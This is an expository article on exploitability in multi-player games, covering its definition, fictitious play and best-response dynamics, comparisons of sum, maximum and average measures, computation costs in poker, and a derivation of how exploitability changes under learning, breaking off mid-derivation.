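# Exploitability in multi-player games: how it is defined, how it changes as players learn, and how it proves convergence to Nash equilibrium

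## Games, Nash equilibrium and best-response learning

The exploitability of a set of strategies is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to their best reply while the others keep their strategies. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Economists and mathematicians use it to measure how far learning players are from equilibrium, and for some classes of games they can prove that it shrinks at a known rate from any starting point. A simple game with two coins introduces nearly all the ideas behind these proofs.

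### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has N players, each with a finite set of actions, and a rule that sets every player's payoff for each combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, player 2 pays player 1 one unit; if they differ, player 1 pays player 2 one unit. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

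A predictable player loses at this game, so players benefit from randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a strategy profile, x = (x_1, ..., x_N), is one mixed strategy for each player. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of this. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, player 1 earns 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per round on average.

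In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) set up games with any finite number of players in this way and noted that expected payoffs are "polylinear forms" in the players' probabilities. This means that when the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, a property that much of what follows depends on.

Write x_-i for the strategies of everyone except player i. Given those, player i can work out what each single action would earn on average, and the list of these numbers is the payoff vector F_i(x). Player 1's payoff vector in matching pennies is (2q − 1, 1 − 2q), heads first, so at q = 0.7 it is (0.4, −0.4). A player who mixes actions earns the same mixture of these numbers. The expected payoff of any strategy y_i is therefore

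u_i(y_i, x_-i) = F_i(x)·y_i,

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". At p = 0.6 this gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.08, as before. Player i's own current strategy has no effect on F_i(x), which depends only on what the others do.

A best response b_i(x) is a strategy y_i that maximizes F_i(x)·y_i. This product is a weighted average of the entries of F_i(x), so it cannot exceed the largest entry. Some single action is therefore always a best response, and a mixture is a best response only if it puts all its weight on actions with the highest payoff. In matching pennies, player 1's best response is heads when q is above one half, tails when q is below one half, and any strategy when q is exactly one half. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so the best response is tails when p is above one half and heads when p is below.

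A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, states that for one large population, x is an equilibrium exactly when F(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every alternative y. The same condition applies to N players if F(x) stacks their payoff vectors, because y may differ from x in a single player's part.

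Matching pennies has one equilibrium, p = q = 1/2. Both payoff vectors are (0, 0) there, so neither player has a positive reason to keep tossing a fair coin, and each would do just as well playing heads every time. Even perfectly rational players who start at such an equilibrium need not stay there, which Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, took as a reason to study how behaviour changes as well as where it could settle.

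### Fictitious play

The oldest proposal for how players might reach an equilibrium that nobody has worked out for them comes from Brown, who wanted a way to compute solutions of games. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a short report for the RAND Corporation, contains both differential equations and a step-by-step version for digital computers. Brown called the method fictitious play in a 1951 paper.

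Each player counts how often the others have played each action, treats these frequencies as the others' mixed strategies, and plays a best response. Here are the first ten rounds of matching pennies, with an arbitrary first round and ties broken in favor of heads.

| Round | Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | Player 1's share of heads so far | Player 2's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
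| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | tails | tails | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 7 | tails | heads | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 9 | tails | heads | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 10 | tails | heads | 3/10 | 1/2 |

In round 11 player 1 goes back to heads, which player 2 is still showing, and the cycle starts again. The four combinations repeat in the same order forever, each lasting one round longer than the one before it, but the shares in the last two columns approach one half. After 36 rounds player 1 has shown heads 39% of the time and player 2 exactly half the time. After 990 rounds player 1's share is 47.8% and player 2's is again exactly half.

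Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved a similar result for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Each such game has a value, which is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. The payoffs guaranteed by the two players' average strategies approach this value from either side. In some games outside this class, the average strategies themselves cycle forever.

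If x_n is the profile of average strategies after n rounds, the rule takes a compact form:

x_{n+1} − x_n = (b(x_n) − x_n)/(n + 1).

In each round, the players' average strategies move towards the current best responses. The steps get shorter because each new round is a smaller fraction of all rounds played.

Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown defined fictitious play with the players updating in turn, so that the second could react to the first player's newest move. Brown mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant, but nearly all later work uses it. The difference matters less for zero-sum games, since Robinson's proof covers both versions, although the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

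With three or more players, fictitious play can track opponents' past moves separately or jointly. *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics* (Sorin, 2011) calls these versions independent fictitious play, which keeps one tally per opponent, and correlated fictitious play, which keeps a tally of the opponents' joint moves. Suppose player 3 profits only when players 1 and 2 both show heads, and those two have alternated between heads–tails and tails–heads. Each has shown heads half the time, so the independent version estimates the chance of two heads as one quarter. The correlated version estimates it as zero, because it has never happened. With only two players, the two versions are the same. The profile x has a separate mixed strategy for each player, so it fits the independent version.

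Here x is the average of past play, while the players' current play is b(x). In the table above, the two never come to resemble each other. The average also doesn't determine what the players have earned. Sorin gives the example of two players who each receive 1 if they choose corresponding actions and 0 otherwise. If both alternate between their two actions, each uses each action half the time on average, but they earn 1 every round if they alternate in step and nothing if they alternate out of step.

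### The same path at another speed

Rounds make the algebra untidy, so most of the theory lets the players move continuously. Let a(τ) be what the players do at time τ, so that t·x(t) is the integral of a from 0 to t. Differentiating both sides gives x + t·dx/dt = a(t). Under fictitious play a(t) is a best response to x(t), and so

dx/dt = (b(x) − x)/t.

Matching pennies becomes very regular in this form. Start the clock at t = 1 with a record in which player 1 has always shown heads and player 2 has shown heads half the time, so that p = 1 and q = 1/2. Player 2 shows tails, q drops below one half at once, and player 1 changes to tails. At t = 2 the averages are p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, and player 2 changes to heads. At t = 3 they are p = 1/3 and q = 1/2, and player 1 changes. One of the players switches at every whole number t = k from then on, and at that moment one average is exactly one half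 while the other misses it by 1/(2k). (Play in separate rounds closes in more slowly, because the players can react only once a round and small overshoots pile up.)

Gilboa and Matsui arrived at nearly the same equation from a different story. They imagined a large population for each role in the game, from which chance draws the people who meet and play. In any short interval a small share of each population notices how people currently behave and changes to a best response; everyone else carries on as before. Their definition also lets people misjudge the current state a little. Without that error, and with people revising at a constant rate, the result is the best-response dynamic:

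dx/ds = b(x) − x.

Each strategy moves straight towards a current best response, at a speed equal to its distance from that response. In this interpretation, x describes a population's current play, and the model includes no record of past play.

The two equations differ only by the factor 1/t, and a change of clock removes it. Put s = ln t, so that t = e^s, and let z(s) = x(e^s) be the fictitious-play path read off on the new clock. By the chain rule,

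dz/ds = e^s · dx/dt = t · (b(x) − x)/t = b(z) − z,

which is the best-response dynamic. The path visits the same points in the same order, as Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, also note, and only the timetable changes. In the coin example the switches come at t = 1, 2, 3, 4 on one clock and at s = 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 on the other. One unit of s multiplies t by about 2.7, so ten units of s take fictitious play from t = 1 to t = 22,026. Anything that decays like e^(−s) under the best-response dynamic therefore decays like 1/t under fictitious play.

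*Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes fictitious play as an Euler discretisation of the best-response dynamic, meaning that it approximates a curve with short straight steps. The steps have lengths 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in the time s, and their sum after n rounds grows like ln n.

Where actions tie, the best response b(x) is not unique, which will matter when taking derivatives. The equation then requires only that play move towards some best response. A solution exists from every starting point, but there may be more than one. For example, in a coordination game, two players want to choose the same action. Sandholm notes that if they start at the equilibrium where both mix, one solution stays there forever, others leave immediately for an equilibrium where each plays a single action, and others do so after a delay.

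### Why progress needs a yardstick

In matching pennies, the players never stop switching moves, though the spells between switches grow longer. Their learning shows in the averages of their past moves. Sorin shows that if these averages converge to a single point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium, because near any other point the best responses stay a fixed distance away and keep pulling the averages off it. This leaves open whether the averages converge, and how close they are to equilibrium after a given number of rounds.

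A player's possible gain from a better reply is much easier to compute than the distance from x to the equilibrium, because it requires only the payoff vector at the current profile. In matching pennies at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, player 1 earns 0.08 and could earn 0.4, a possible gain of 0.32. Computing the distance requires knowing the equilibrium. That is easy in matching pennies, but in most games of any size the equilibrium is unknown, and finding it may be the reason for running the learning process, as it was for Brown.

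Distance to equilibrium is also a flawed measure of progress because a game may have several equilibria. The coordination game that Gilboa and Matsui discuss has three: both players choose left, both choose right, or both mix half and half. If a pair of strategies starts close to the mixed equilibrium and drifts towards both players choosing left, it is making good progress, but its distance from the other two equilibria grows. A useful measure should reach zero at every equilibrium, without requiring us to specify in advance which one the players will find.

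A standard tool for arguments of this type is the Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that falls along every path of a process and is zero only at the states where the process should end up. For example, when a marble sinks through thick syrup to the bottom of a bowl, its height above the lowest point is a Lyapunov function. The height keeps falling and is zero only at the bottom, so one can tell where the marble will end up without tracing its route.

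A falling quantity could still level off above zero, so a proof also needs some control over how fast it falls. Brown's arguments for the continuous version were heuristic, and according to the abstract of *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games*, the standard formal proof is Harris's from 1998, which uses Lyapunov functions. Exploitability is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. It is a sum of possible gains, none of which can be negative, and it is zero only when no player can gain, so it meets two of the three requirements in every game. Whether it also falls as the players learn depends on the game.

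## How exploitability is defined when there are many players

Player i's gain from deviating, δ_i(x), is the best payoff that player i could get while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, minus the payoff that player i gets now:

δ_i(x) = max over y_i of F_i(x)·y_i − F_i(x)·x_i.

The maximum is the largest entry of the payoff vector F_i(x). Each action's payoff falls short of this maximum by some amount, possibly zero, and δ_i(x) is the average of these shortfalls, weighted by how likely player i is to play each action. In matching pennies at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, player 1's payoff from tails falls short by 0.8. Player 1 plays tails with probability 0.4, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Player 2's payoff vector is (−0.2, 0.2), so heads falls short by 0.4. Since player 2 plays heads with probability 0.7, the gain is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

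Exploitability is the sum of these gains over all players:

φ(x) = δ_1(x) + ... + δ_N(x) = max over y of F(x)·(y − x).

In the coin game it is 0.60. The right-hand form holds because F(x)·(y − x) is a sum of one term per player, F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i), and each y_i can be chosen independently, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising each term separately. A profile of best responses b(x) attains the maximum, so φ(x) = F(x)·(b(x) − x). The best-response dynamic also moves in the direction b(x) − x, which is a large part of why φ suits that dynamic.

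### Three players in a triangle

With two players it is hard to see what is special about many, so take three players who sit in a triangle and play matching pennies with both neighbours. Each shows the same coin to both. Player i wins a unit from player i + 1 if their coins match and loses a unit if they differ; with player i − 1 it is the other way round. (After player 3 comes player 1.) Let m_i be player i's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, a number between −1 and 1. A match between i and i + 1 is then worth m_i·m_{i+1} to player i on average, and the payoffs are

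u_i = m_i(m_{i+1} − m_{i−1}).

The three payoffs always add up to zero. Heads earns player i the difference m_{i+1} − m_{i−1} and tails earns the negative of it, so the best available payoff is |m_{i+1} − m_{i−1}|. Since the current payoffs cancel in the sum,

φ = |m_2 − m_3| + |m_3 − m_1| + |m_1 − m_2|.

In the profile (1, 0, −1), player 1 always shows heads, player 2 tosses a fair coin and player 3 always shows tails.

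| Player | Payoff now | Payoff from heads | Payoff from tails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Exploitability φ is 4 here. The three pairwise distances between three points on a line add up to twice the distance between the outermost points, so φ is twice the spread of the m_i and can be at most 4 in this game. It is zero when m_1 = m_2 = m_3. The equilibria therefore form a line of profiles, from everyone always showing tails, through everyone tossing a fair coin, to everyone always showing heads. The derivative of φ describes how exploitability changes in this game as the players learn.

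### Zero exactly at equilibrium

The exploitability φ(x) is zero exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium. No gain δ_i(x) can be negative, because player i can always keep the current strategy, so the sum φ(x) is zero only if every gain is zero. If δ_i(x) = 0, player i puts no probability on any action that is worse than the best one, so x_i is a best response. When this holds for every player, x is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so every δ_i(x) is zero and so is φ(x).

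The form with the maximum gives the same result, since φ(x) = 0 then means that F(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y, which is Sandholm's condition for an equilibrium. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) proves the result for a wider class of games, in which one player's choices may restrict another's.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, so the smallest value of φ is always 0. Anyone trying to lower φ knows in advance what value to aim for, but not which strategies reach it.

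### From Nikaidô and Isoda to NashConv

The idea is about as old as fictitious play. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, introduced a function of two profiles that compares what each player gets at x with what the same player would get from y_i against the others' unchanged strategies. In terms of payoffs it is

Ψ(x, y) = Σ [u_i(y_i, x_-i) − u_i(x)].

Maximising over y gives the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, warn against reading this maximum as the total the players would gain if they all switched together. In the triangle, when the payoffs are (1, 0, −1), the best responses are heads, tails and heads. If players 2 and 3 both switch, the payoffs become (−2, 0, 2). Player 2 would have gained 2 by switching alone but now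 gains nothing, and player 1 loses 3 without having moved. The changes in payoff add up to 0, although φ was 4.

Ψ is also called the Ky Fan function, for instance in *Noncooperative Convex Games* (Flam and Ruszczynski, 1994). In that paper, a coordinator proposes x, and Σ [u_i(y_i, x_-i) − u_i(x)], with each y_i a best response, is the overall regret of the proposal. (In learning theory, "regret" now usually refers to past rounds.) The paper's examples include matrix games with any number of players in which the transfers between each pair sum to zero. The triangle is one such game. The paper shows that Ψ is convex in x for these games. φ is then convex too, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

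Optimisation researchers call functions of this kind gap functions. *A Variable-Metric Non-monotone Line Search Method for Mixed Variational Inequalities* (2026) defines a gap function as one that is non-negative everywhere and zero exactly at the solutions of the problem. The problem here is a variational inequality, in which we seek an x such that F(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y. Its most direct gap function is the maximum of F(x)·(y − x) over y, and *A Primal-Dual Algorithmic Framework for Constrained Convex Minimization* (2014) uses Auslender's name for a function built this way.

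For mixed strategies in finite games, Auslender's form equals the maximum of Ψ, because each payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. The two can differ when payoffs are nonlinear. Suppose a single player picks any number y from −1 to 1, earns −y², and currently picks 1/2. Moving to 0 would gain 1/4, which is the maximum of Ψ. The slope of the payoff at 1/2 is −1, so Auslender's form is the maximum of −(y − 1/2), which is 3/2. When payoffs are concave in a player's own choice, Auslender's form is never smaller than the gain and can be larger, so a result about φ in matrix games may not hold in, say, games where firms choose quantities.

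By the 2000s, the function was being used for computation. In *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions*, von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006) used a regularised Ψ to turn the search for equilibria into optimisation problems. Marrinan and colleagues also subtract a penalty (α/2)‖y − x‖² before maximising over y. The penalty makes the best reply unique and the resulting function smooth. The function keeps the same zeros, because a short step of length h towards a better strategy gains an amount proportional to h, while the penalty is only a multiple of h². *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) still uses this construction, under the names value function and gap function.

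Machine-learning researchers came to use the sum of the gains through work on poker. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls it NashConv and uses it to score strategies that neural networks learned in two- and three-player Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) states that exploitability, NashConv and the maximum of Ψ are the same function. In economics, *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) uses the same sum as a Lyapunov function for games with any number of players.

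### The older meaning, for two players

Exploitability was originally defined for a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. If v is the value of the game to player 1, the exploitability of a strategy x_1 is v minus the least x_1 can earn against any opponent strategy. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the value is 0. If player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6, the worst opponent for player 1 always shows tails. Player 1 then loses 0.2 a round on average, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.2. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7, player 2 loses an average of 0.4 a round against an opponent who always shows heads.

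These two losses add up to 0.60, which is again φ, although neither equals a gain from deviating (0.32 and 0.28). Player 1's worst-case payoff is the negative of the most that player 2 could earn against x_1, so the loss of x_1 is v + max u_2(x_1, ·). Likewise, the loss of x_2 is −v + max u_1(·, x_2). The value v cancels when the losses are added, leaving the sum of the two best available payoffs. This sum equals φ because the players' current payoffs also cancel. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out the practical benefit of being able to compute the sum without knowing the value of the game. Martin and Sandholm note that for two players this sum is the duality gap of optimisation theory.

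With a third player this meaning breaks down in several places.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts the player most. In the triangle, if player 1 leans towards heads, the worst the others can do is choose m_2 = −1 and m_3 = 1, and player 1 then loses 2m_1. The definition of a best response gives players 2 and 3 no reason to choose these values together, so they would have to set out to harm player 1.

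There may also be no single benchmark v to measure losses from. As Nash remarked at the end of the 1950 paper, all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, but this need not hold in other games. One could instead use the payoff that a player can guarantee alone. In the triangle, player 1 can guarantee 0 by tossing a fair coin. "Always heads" then has a worst-case loss of 2, even though it is player 1's strategy in the equilibrium (1, 1, 1). A measure that equals 2 at an equilibrium can't be used to prove convergence to equilibrium.

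Finally, exploitability has to be defined for the whole profile, because whether one player's strategy is exploitable depends on what the others play. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. This can fail with more players. Combining player 1's strategy from the equilibrium (1, 1, 1) with the other two players' strategies from the equilibrium (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), where φ = 2.

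### Sum, maximum and average

Papers do not all define exploitability the same way for many players, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses "exploitability" only for the largest gain available to any single player, and treats the sum of the players' gains as a smoother substitute that is easier to minimise. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, also take the maximum. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a widely used software library for games, divides the sum by the number of players, as a convention for two-player games with a constant total payoff. Timbers and colleagues do the same. The function "measure_exploitability" in Wan (2021), *Source code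 for malib.utils.exploitability*, returns the plain sum.

Ganzfried motivates taking the maximum over players by starting from the larger of the two players' worst-case losses in a zero-sum game. This differs slightly from the largest gain from deviating. In matching pennies, if the players choose heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the larger loss is 0.4 and the larger gain is 0.32. Both measures are zero at the same profiles, so the difference doesn't matter when searching for equilibria, but their values are not interchangeable.

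The usual standard for "nearly an equilibrium" is the ε-equilibrium, a profile at which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. By definition, this means that the maximum is at most ε. Since

max δ_i ≤ φ ≤ N · max δ_i,

the other measures translate as follows.

| Measure | Value at (1, 0, −1) | If the measure is at most ε, the profile is |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, φ | 4 | an ε-equilibrium |
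| Maximum | 2 | an ε-equilibrium, and conversely |
| Average, φ/N | 4/3 | an Nε-equilibrium |

The sum of the players' gains may be much larger than the largest gain, but it is never smaller. The average can be smaller, so it can make a profile look closer to equilibrium than it is. The triangle at (1, 0, −1) is a 2-equilibrium and not an ε-equilibrium for any smaller ε, yet the average is only 4/3. If the game also had 97 players with nothing to gain, the average would fall to 0.04, while two players could still gain 2 each. The average is still the natural choice for a continuum of players, where a plain sum over individuals makes no sense.

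Because the gain δ_i weights each action's shortfall by its probability, a player in an ε-equilibrium may use an action that is 100 units worse than the best one, as long as its probability is at most ε/100. The stricter well-supported ε-equilibrium rules out any action that falls short by more than ε, however rarely the player uses it.

### Continuity, payoff scale and the number of players

The entries of F(x) are sums of products of probabilities, so they change continuously with x. The maximum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so φ is continuous in every finite game. In the triangle, changing one m_i by h changes φ by at most 2h. Best responses, however, can jump. A tiny change in m_2 − m_3 from negative to positive switches player 1's best response from tails to heads, but φ barely changes because the two actions are equally good when m_2 = m_3.

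φ has corners at such ties. The expression |m_2 − m_3| has one wherever m_2 = m_3, and all three corners meet along the line of equilibria. Ganzfried notes that in general the function is neither convex nor differentiable. Any argument that uses a derivative must deal with the corners.

Exploitability is measured in the same units as the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles φ at every profile without changing the equilibria, so a value of 0.01 can be judged large or small only relative to the size of the payoffs. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or any amount that depends only on what the others do, leaves φ unchanged because the added amount appears in both terms of δ_i and cancels. Rescaling a single player's payoffs preserves the equilibria but changes that player's weight in the sum. It would also break the cancellation that gave φ its simple form in the triangle.

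The sum also grows with the number of players. For ten separate triangles, each at (1, 0, −1), φ is 40, compared with 4 for one triangle, although each player's possible gain is the same. The maximum stays at 2 and the average at 4/3. Ewerhart and Valkanova point out that in large networks the sum is a poor guide to how much any individual could still gain, and that a larger network may need longer to reach an ε-equilibrium even if the sum shrinks at the same rate. With 1,000 players, φ = 1 could mean that one player can gain 1, or that every player can gain 0.001. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, φ can be as large as N, so a bound on φ is best judged relative to N.

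### What φ does not measure

NashConv is only loosely a distance from equilibrium, though Lanctot and colleagues write that it can be interpreted as one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, has a small game in which a near-equilibrium gives payoffs very different from those of the actual equilibrium. The same is true of the following game, in which one player chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right.

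| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1.01, 1 | 100, 100 |

Bottom is always better than top, and the other player's best response to bottom is right, so bottom–right is the only equilibrium. At top–left, the player choosing top could gain 0.01 by switching to bottom, and the other could gain nothing. Exploitability φ is therefore 0.01, even though neither player uses their equilibrium action and each earns 99 less than at the equilibrium. In a fixed game, φ can tend to zero only if the profile approaches the set of equilibria. But for any given small value of φ, there are games in which a profile with that value is far from every equilibrium.

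Exploitability also doesn't measure what coalitions can gain, since every gain in the sum comes from one player moving alone. At (1, 1, 1) in the triangle, all payoffs are 0 and φ = 0. If players 2 and 3 agree to switch to m_2 = −1 and m_3 = 1/2, player 2 earns 1/2, player 3 earns 1, and player 1 loses 3/2 without having changed strategy. Player 1 can lose even without such an agreement, because player 2 is indifferent between heads and tails at (1, 1, 1), and switching to tails moves 2 units from player 1 to player 3. At (0, 0, 0), where φ is also 0, player 1's fair coin earns 0 whatever the others do.

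φ also does not measure welfare. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5, φ is 4 at mutual cooperation and 0 at mutual defection. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection removes all exploitability but lowers each player's payoff by 2.

Exploitability and head-to-head results measure different things and can diverge widely. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one hidden weakness is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both. In Leduc poker, they trained a standard learning agent that lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player. Exploitability summed over a pair of such agents was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, slightly worse than the total of 4.74 for two players who act at random.

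### The cost of computing it

Computing φ for the triangle takes a few subtractions. In general, it requires the payoff vectors, and the payoff table for N players with K actions each has K^N cells. With ten players and ten actions each, the table has ten billion cells, each holding ten payoffs. Lanctot and colleagues faced the same growth in their tables of learned strategies and modified their algorithm to avoid storing them. If the ten players interact only in pairs, as in the triangle, 45 two-player tables with 200 numbers each are enough to describe the whole game.

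Sequential games with hidden information add another difficulty, because a strategy must specify what to do in every situation a player can distinguish. Ganzfried's test case is a simplified three-player poker game. With five cards, each player has 20 such situations and two choices in each, which gives about a million pure strategies. Each player's strategy can be described more compactly with 40 numbers, and a best response can then be found by solving a linear programme, though the programme still grows with the game tree. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at roughly 10^14 decision points, where computing an exact best response is barely feasible, and the no-limit version at around 10^160, where it is infeasible.

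The way round this is to look for a good reply instead of the best one. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, player i faces an ordinary decision problem, and a learning algorithm can search for a strategy z_i that does well in it. Whatever it finds,

Σ [F_i(x)·z_i − F_i(x)·x_i] ≤ φ(x),

because no z_i can beat the maximum. An approximate best response therefore yields a lower bound. A large value proves that the profile is exploitable. A small value may only mean that the search was poor.

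Estimates of exploitability can be poor, as tests show where the true value is known. Timbers and colleagues tested three deliberately bad strategies in no-limit hold'em with a restricted set of bets. They compared their own method, which learns a reply using a neural network and search, with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb. Values are in big blinds, the size of the larger forced bet.

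| Strategy tested | True sum of gains | Learned reply | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned reply missed almost a third of the value against a player who always calls, and the rule of thumb missed over a third against a random player. The rule of thumb assumes that the opponent always calls, which explains its good result against a player who does. Neither method is better against every strategy, and the size of the error depends on the strategy being tested, so a fixed factor can't correct for it.

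If a researcher estimates payoffs from simulated games and picks the reply with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high. It can even exceed the true maximum, so it is not a reliable lower bound. Evaluating the chosen reply in fresh games removes this bias. Some approximations also don't sum the gains of all players. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) trains a reply for one representative agent and reports that agent's gain as approximate NashConv. If the N agents are interchangeable, the full sum is N times as large.

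*Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) reduces the computation further by replacing the best reply with a single step in the direction that lowers the player's own cost fastest. The resulting function is zero wherever no player can improve by an infinitesimal step. In games with curved payoffs, that can include points where a player could still gain by a large jump, so a value of zero no longer proves that the profile is an equilibrium.

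## The derivative of exploitability under best-response learning

If only player i learns and everyone else keeps the same strategy, the payoff vector F_i stays fixed while player i moves towards a best response b_i. After a short time h, player i's strategy is roughly x_i + h(b_i − x_i). Player i's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so this step closes a fraction h of the gap between the current payoff and the best available one. That gap is the gain from deviating, δ_i, so it shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, dδ_i/ds = −δ_i, in any game.

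When everyone learns at once, each player still closes the gap in this way, but the others' moves change F_i and with it the size of the gap. Adding up over the players gives

dφ/ds = −φ + Q.

Here −φ is the total effect of the players' steps on their own gains, and the interaction term Q is the total effect of their steps on one another's gains.

### The calculation line by line

Exploitability is φ(x) = F(x)·(b − x) = F·b − F·x. As the players move, F, b and x may all change, so the product rule gives four terms:

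dφ/ds = (dF/ds)·b + F·(db/ds) − (dF/ds)·x − F·(dx/ds).

The envelope theorem, explained below, removes the second term. The first and third both contain dF/ds, and together they leave

dφ/ds = (dF/ds)·(b − x) − F·(dx/ds).

Under the best-response dynamic dx/ds = b − x, so the last term is −F·(b − x), which is −φ. For the other term, the chain rule gives dF/ds = DF(x)(b − x). DF(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F, and its entry in the row of action a and the column of action c is the rate at which the payoff to a rises with the probability of c. Hence

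dφ/ds = −φ + Q, with Q = (b − x)ᵀ DF(x) (b − x).

Let z = b − x be the velocity. The product DF(x)z gives the rate at which each action's payoff changes as everyone moves. Multiplying by z again weights each of these rates by how fast that action's own probability is changing, which is negative if the probability is shrinking. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, interpret this kind of expression as a comparison between the actions people are taking up and those they are abandoning. Q is positive when the payoffs of the actions being taken up improve by more than those of the actions being abandoned.

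Their setting is a game between large populations, where the payoff to an action may depend on how many people in the same population use it. With N individual players F_i does not depend on x_i, so the blocks of DF that would link a player to itself contain only zeros. The derivation is otherwise the same. It is shortest for a single population whose members meet in pairs and play a game with payoff matrix A. There F(x) = Ax and DF is A itself, and Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, gets the derivative in one line:

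−(b − x)·Ax + (b − x)·A(b − x).

The calculation uses dx/ds = b − x twice. If the players moved with some other velocity v, the same steps would give (b − x)ᵀ DF(x) v − F·v. F·v would no longer equal φ, and the first term would have different vectors on the two sides of DF, so a condition on the sign of zᵀ DF(x) z would not constrain it. This is the practical reason for pairing φ with best-response learning rather than with an arbitrary rule that improves payoffs.

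### Why the change in the best response drops out

While a player has a single best action, b_i stays constant, so db_i/ds is zero. The envelope theorem covers the moments when actions tie and b_i may jump. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove in a few lines a version that they trace to Danskin (1966).

Let g_a(s) be the payoff to action a at time s, and let g*(s) be the largest of these payoffs. Suppose a is a best action at time s, and take any other time r. At time r action a earns at most the maximum, so

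g*(s) − g*(r) ≤ g_a(s) − g_a(r).

We divide by s − r and let r approach s. If r is earlier than s, g* rises no faster than g_a. If r is later, s − r is negative, so the inequality reverses and g* rises no more slowly than g_a. The two slopes are therefore equal wherever both exist, which is at almost every time because payoffs along the path change at a bounded rate. The exceptions are the corners of φ, which matter when the derivative is integrated over time.

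The theorem is less obvious when players choose from a continuum and the best response shifts continuously. Suppose a choice y earns ay − y²/2. The best choice is y = a, which earns a²/2. If a rises by a small amount h, the best payoff rises by ah + h²/2. A player who keeps the old choice still gains ah, so adjusting y adds only h²/2, which does not affect the derivative.

### Q as a sum over pairs of players

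For N players Q splits into pieces that are easier to interpret. The part of Q that belongs to player i is z_i·(dF_i/ds). F_i is linear in the strategy of each other player j, so when j moves with velocity z_j, F_i changes at a rate that we find by putting z_j where x_j stood. This gives

z_i·(dF_i/ds) = Σ_{j≠i} u_i(z_i, z_j, x_-ij),

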